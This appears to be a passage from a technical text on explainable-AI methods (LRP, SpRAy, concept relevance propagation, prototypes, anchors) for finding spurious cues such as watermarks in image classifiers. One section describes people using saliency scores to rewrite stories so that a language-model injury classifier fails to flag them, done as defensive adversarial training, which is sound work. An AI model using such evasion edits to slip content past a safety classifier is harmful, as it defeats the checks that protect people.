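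Participants had to answer for every input, so these figures do not strictly measure human precision. Perhaps people could be very precise with a gradient map if they used it only for inputs it covers. But a heatmap doesn't show which inputs those are, so such precision would be hard to achieve in practice.

The evidence for deep Taylor maps is even more indirect, because none of these studies used the z⁺ or bounded-pixel rules. The cat and horse study used a version of the αβ rule that is set by hand. The z⁺ rule may also help people less when they have to predict which of two classes a network will choose, because its maps for different classes can be almost identical.

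The claim about effort is largely untested for both kinds of map. The anchors study timed each prediction, but only with anchors, LIME or no explanation. In the experiment with curves, participants typically finished the instructions, 40 predictions and a questionnaire in about 12 minutes, or less than 20 seconds per curve. This suggests that people can read a simple heatmap quickly, but more than half of the participants shown fully correct heatmaps could not predict the AI reliably. The noisy gradient maps that Nguyen and colleagues rejected in their pilot study are probably harder to use.

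To test the 2016 claim directly, researchers would show people gradient or deep Taylor maps during training, let them answer "I don't know" for new inputs, and time their answers. They would also need a control group that sees the same predictions without maps.

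## Combining many explanations into a claim about the model

People can predict little about other inputs from a single heatmap, so researchers often compute explanations for hundreds or thousands of inputs and look for patterns among them. They may choose a few explanations that together cover many inputs, group similar heatmaps, or identify the learned features behind the highlighted areas. Any pattern they find is a hypothesis about the model, for example that it recognises horses by a copyright tag.

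### Choosing a few explanations that cover many inputs

Anchor rules state which inputs they apply to, so it is easy to count how many inputs a set of them covers. Ribeiro and colleagues use these counts in a procedure called submodular pick:

1. Compute anchors for a set of inputs.
2. Select the anchor that applies to the most inputs.
3. Add the anchor that applies to the most remaining inputs, and repeat until there are as many anchors as the user wants to read.

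Suppose the features of the two-unit network are spread evenly from 0 to 3, and the network answers "yes" for scores of at least 2.5. Then all three anchors in the table have a precision of at least 95%.

| Anchor | Answer | Inputs covered | Inputs added to the first anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ is below 1.25 | No | 42% | |
| x₁ is below 2 and x₂ is at least 1.5 | No | 33% | 12.5% |
| x₁ is at least 1.75 and x₂ is at most 1 | Yes | 14% | 14% |

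The procedure first selects the anchor with 42% coverage. It then adds the one with 14% rather than the one with 33%, because the first anchor already covers most of the inputs under the 33% anchor. "Submodular" means that an anchor never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set. For goals of this kind, choosing the best anchor at each step guarantees at least 63% of the coverage of the best set of the same size.

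Combining anchors can greatly increase coverage. For the boosted trees that predict re-arrest, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases on average, while ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about 50%. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues needed only two anchors to cover 65% of the income data and 81% of a hospital readmissions dataset. They note that both models behave simply over much of the input space, which suits short rules.

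Submodular pick requires knowing which inputs each explanation covers. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues had to assume that an explanation covers every input within a chosen distance, and a gradient or deep Taylor map would need a similar assumption. The procedure also favours explanations of common behaviour. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, a rule describing only that fault adds at most 1% to the coverage, so the procedure will probably not select it.

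### Grouping similar heatmaps

Heatmaps do not state their coverage, but researchers can group them by similarity. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a method for this called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was actually responding to the questioner's reactions. SpRAy looks for models that similarly get the right answer for the wrong reason:

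1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, using LRP.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20×20 cells, by adding up the scores within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the resulting graph into clusters.
4. Check how clearly the clusters separate.
5. Look at examples from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps and D has each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of heatmaps. For four heatmaps that form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, and the large gap after the second still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues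 used a normalised version of this matrix to compare classes of different sizes.

Their best-known example is a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark with 9,963 photographs. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that applies a linear formula to statistics about small patches of the image. It detected horses almost as well as a neural network did, with an average precision of 80.5% compared with 81.6%. SpRAy found four clusters among its heatmaps for horse images:

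- a horse and rider
- a copyright tag in portrait-format images
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events
- a copyright tag in landscape-format images

About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag near the bottom. Samek and Müller write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the benchmark's images were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a watermark. The benchmark's organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for years.

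Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the pattern by editing images. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they added the tag. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's prediction. The tag clusters did not appear when they grouped the photographs themselves or the neural network's heatmaps, so the clusters reflected how this classifier used the images.

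The neural network's treatment of aeroplanes is better evidence for clustering than the horse case, where the researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps. To make the photographs square, the researchers had padded them by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes, but it stood out as a cluster. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

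SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best for cues that stay in the same place. Even the copyright tag formed two clusters, probably because it fell on different cells in portrait and landscape images. A cue that can appear anywhere, such as a tennis ball next to a dog, might not form a cluster.

If researchers already know which objects to look for, they can measure relevance on those objects instead. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for neural networks learning Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They divided each object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen area. During training, the ball became important first and then the paddle. After about 50 of the 200 training stages, relevance also rose on the tunnels that let the ball get behind the bricks. Gradient maps of the same networks did not highlight the tunnels,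 so the patterns in a summary can depend on the local method used.

### Finding out what a highlighted area stands for

A heatmap shows which parts of an input contributed to the prediction, but not which features the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by computing a separate heatmap for each internal feature. The method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), passes relevance down to a chosen layer, keeps only the part that reaches one channel of that layer, and passes that part on to the input.

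The two-unit network shows what an ordinary heatmap can hide. At the input (2, 3), both units have the value 1 and the output is 2. The basic LRP rule gives these scores:

| Relevance that passes through | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | −3 |
| h₂ | −2 | 3 |
| Both units | 2 | 0 |

The separate maps show that x₂ contributes negatively to the output through h₁ and positively through h₂. These contributions cancel in the combined map, so x₂ appears irrelevant there.

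Achtibat and colleagues find out what a channel represents by collecting the images in which it received the most relevance and showing only the parts that mattered. Researchers more often choose the images that activate a channel most strongly, but strong activation does not show how the network uses the channel. In one network, several channels responded to buttons on both remote controls and laptops. Channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the opposite.

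Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The channels most relevant to that area responded to written characters. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and found that the watermark had helped the network but was not essential, since the network could also recognise the safe by other features. They then searched for other images in which one of these channels was important and found similar watermarks in several other classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". But the network also used this channel for a puma's whiskers and for spiders' webs, so deleting it could harm correct predictions.

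In a user study, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier's predictions. With CRP, they were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Participants were nevertheless most confident with integrated gradients, and they rated CRP as the least clear. The researchers had told them about the border, so the study does not show that CRP helps people discover a cue they do not suspect.

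A person also has to find a name that fits the example images, which is difficult if a channel has several uses or several channels share the same use. Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method had reached models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, but lists duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed, among the approach's weaknesses. A feature named in one run may therefore be missing from the next.

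### Comparing a prediction with typical ones

A network can have hundreds of channels, too many for a person to examine for every image. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, summarise them with prototypes, which are typical patterns of channel relevance for a class:

1. For each training image of the class, list how much relevance each channel received.
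2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these lists, so that each distribution describes one group of similar predictions.
3. Use the centre of each distribution as a prototype, and illustrate it with the nearest training image.
4. For a new image, measure how well its relevance scores fit the distributions, and subtract the nearest prototype to see which channels count more or less than usual.

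For one photograph of a flamingo, the comparison showed that water contributed more than usual to the prediction and the colour red contributed less. The lists are organised by channel instead of position, so a cue can contribute to the same pattern wherever it appears in the picture. They also separate similar classes better than activations do. When Dreyer and colleagues assigned new images to one of eight related animal classes by their nearest prototype, they were right in 56% to 71% of cases with LRP scores, depending on the network, compared with 28% to 40% with each channel's highest activation.

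The prototypes revealed several problems in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The main prototype for "carton" relied heavily on a watermark of Chinese characters. A separate group of carton images had cats sitting in the boxes, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". The cats were an exception, but the watermark was part of the typical pattern, so someone who checked only unusual predictions would have missed it.

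The method of Dreyer and colleagues can also flag inputs that fit none of the known patterns, which gives some indication of where the summary applies. For networks trained on bird species, it separated birds from unrelated images with an average score of 98.0 out of 100, compared with 92.0 for a method that uses the network's confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an existing method did slightly better. The distributions become unreliable when a class has few images, and the user must choose how many prototypes to fit.

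### Cues that nobody suspects

Successful examples do not show how often such methods miss a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks with known faults. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. These cues are spurious because they predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it.

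They first checked that the faulty networks used the cue and that the sound ones did not. Then they compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The table gives the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal map for images with a hospital tag, measured by the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical.

| Heatmap | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
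|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but for dogs, they highlighted it about as much when the network did not use it. A user could therefore wrongly conclude that the network has this fault. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35 even when the network relied on that background.

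Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who has only images without the cue. On such images, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps of networks with and without the tag fault had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers conclude that these maps would not reveal the fault. They are probably right, but the figures alone don't establish this. On the researchers' own scale, the figures indicate mostly weak similarity, so the maps did differ. In practice, though, a user normally has no sound network for comparison and cannot tell which differences matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and suggests, more favourably, that some of them may be effective.

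Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

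| Shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, with warning | Faulty, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With or without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty classifier lower than the sound one, so the explanations made some difference. But 3 is the middle of the rating scale, and only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier. TCAV requires the user to suggest the concept, so it suits suspected cues better than unknown ones.

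These results do not contradict the aeroplane example, because Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps one at a time and did not include relevance propagation or SpRAy. They also examined an automatic method that cuts images into segments and clusters these into concepts. Its segmentation step isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Some methods may still detect a cue without a clear outline. Dreyer and colleagues found that a network associated blurred images with "Windsor tie" because many training photographs of ties had a low resolution. They noticed this when an unrelated blurred photograph matched the prototype for ties.

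Any method that looks for patterns also depends on its sample. If a cue appears in a fifth of a class's images, as the horse tag did, a random sample of ten images has only an 11% chance of missing it. If it appears in 1% of them, even a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and one or two examples are unlikely to form a visible cluster. A larger sample does not help if the cue is missing from the whole dataset.

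### Searching for failures near one example

Attributions can also help people find a model's failures without a summary of its overall behaviour. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to detect whether a continuation of a story describes an injury. People then tried to rewrite passages to bring the classifier's score below a threshold while still describing an injury. Their editing tool used saliency scores to help them replace or insert tokens. The researchers added some of the successful rewrites to the training data for later classifiers.

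The attributions only had to suggest where to edit. The classifier's new score showed whether an edit had worked, so a misleading suggestion wasted time but did not lead to a false conclusion. The rewrites are therefore good evidence of failures, even if the attributions were unfaithful. But each search stayed close to one existing passage and required a lot of human work, which makes the approach hard to scale. Failing to find a rewrite near one passage is also weak evidence about the rest of the input space.

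### Confirming a pattern

Barez and colleagues report growing calls for claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable and reproducible. The claim that a model "looks at the tag" is too vague to meet that standard. A researcher could instead predict that adding the tag to a car picture will change the model's answer to "horse". This prediction can fail, and other researchers can repeat the test.

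Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score measures such an effect. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the associated class. The score is the fraction of these images for which the prediction then changed to that class. They classed models above 0.85 as faulty, and models below 0.1 for every cue and class as sound. The score depends only on the model's outputs, so researchers can use it to confirm or reject a pattern even if the heatmaps that suggested it are unreliable.

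Adding a cue tests whether it is enough to produce a prediction, while removing it tests whether the prediction depends on it. For the horse classifier, the tag was enough to produce the answer "horse" in some pictures and necessary for it in others. Switching off the watermark channels showed that the network could classify the safe without them. An edit may also affect the model because it looks unnatural. Researchers can check this by making a similar edit without the cue, such as adding a different piece of text of the same size.

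Once tests have confirmed a cue, people can use it much like an anchor and expect the model to answer "horse" if a picture contains the tag. They can measure this rule's precision and coverage on new data, which they can't do for the scope of the original heatmaps.

Retraining can show whether the training data caused the problem. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on the same images with and without the added cue, and only the networks trained with the cue relied on it. With an existing dataset, developers can remove the cue from every training image, train a new model and repeat the test. Because the new model is a different one, they cannot use it to confirm how the original made its predictions. It may also learn another shortcut. The horse classifier also relied on hurdles, and could have depended on them more if the tags had been missing. The developers would therefore have to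 compute and group the new model's heatmaps as well.
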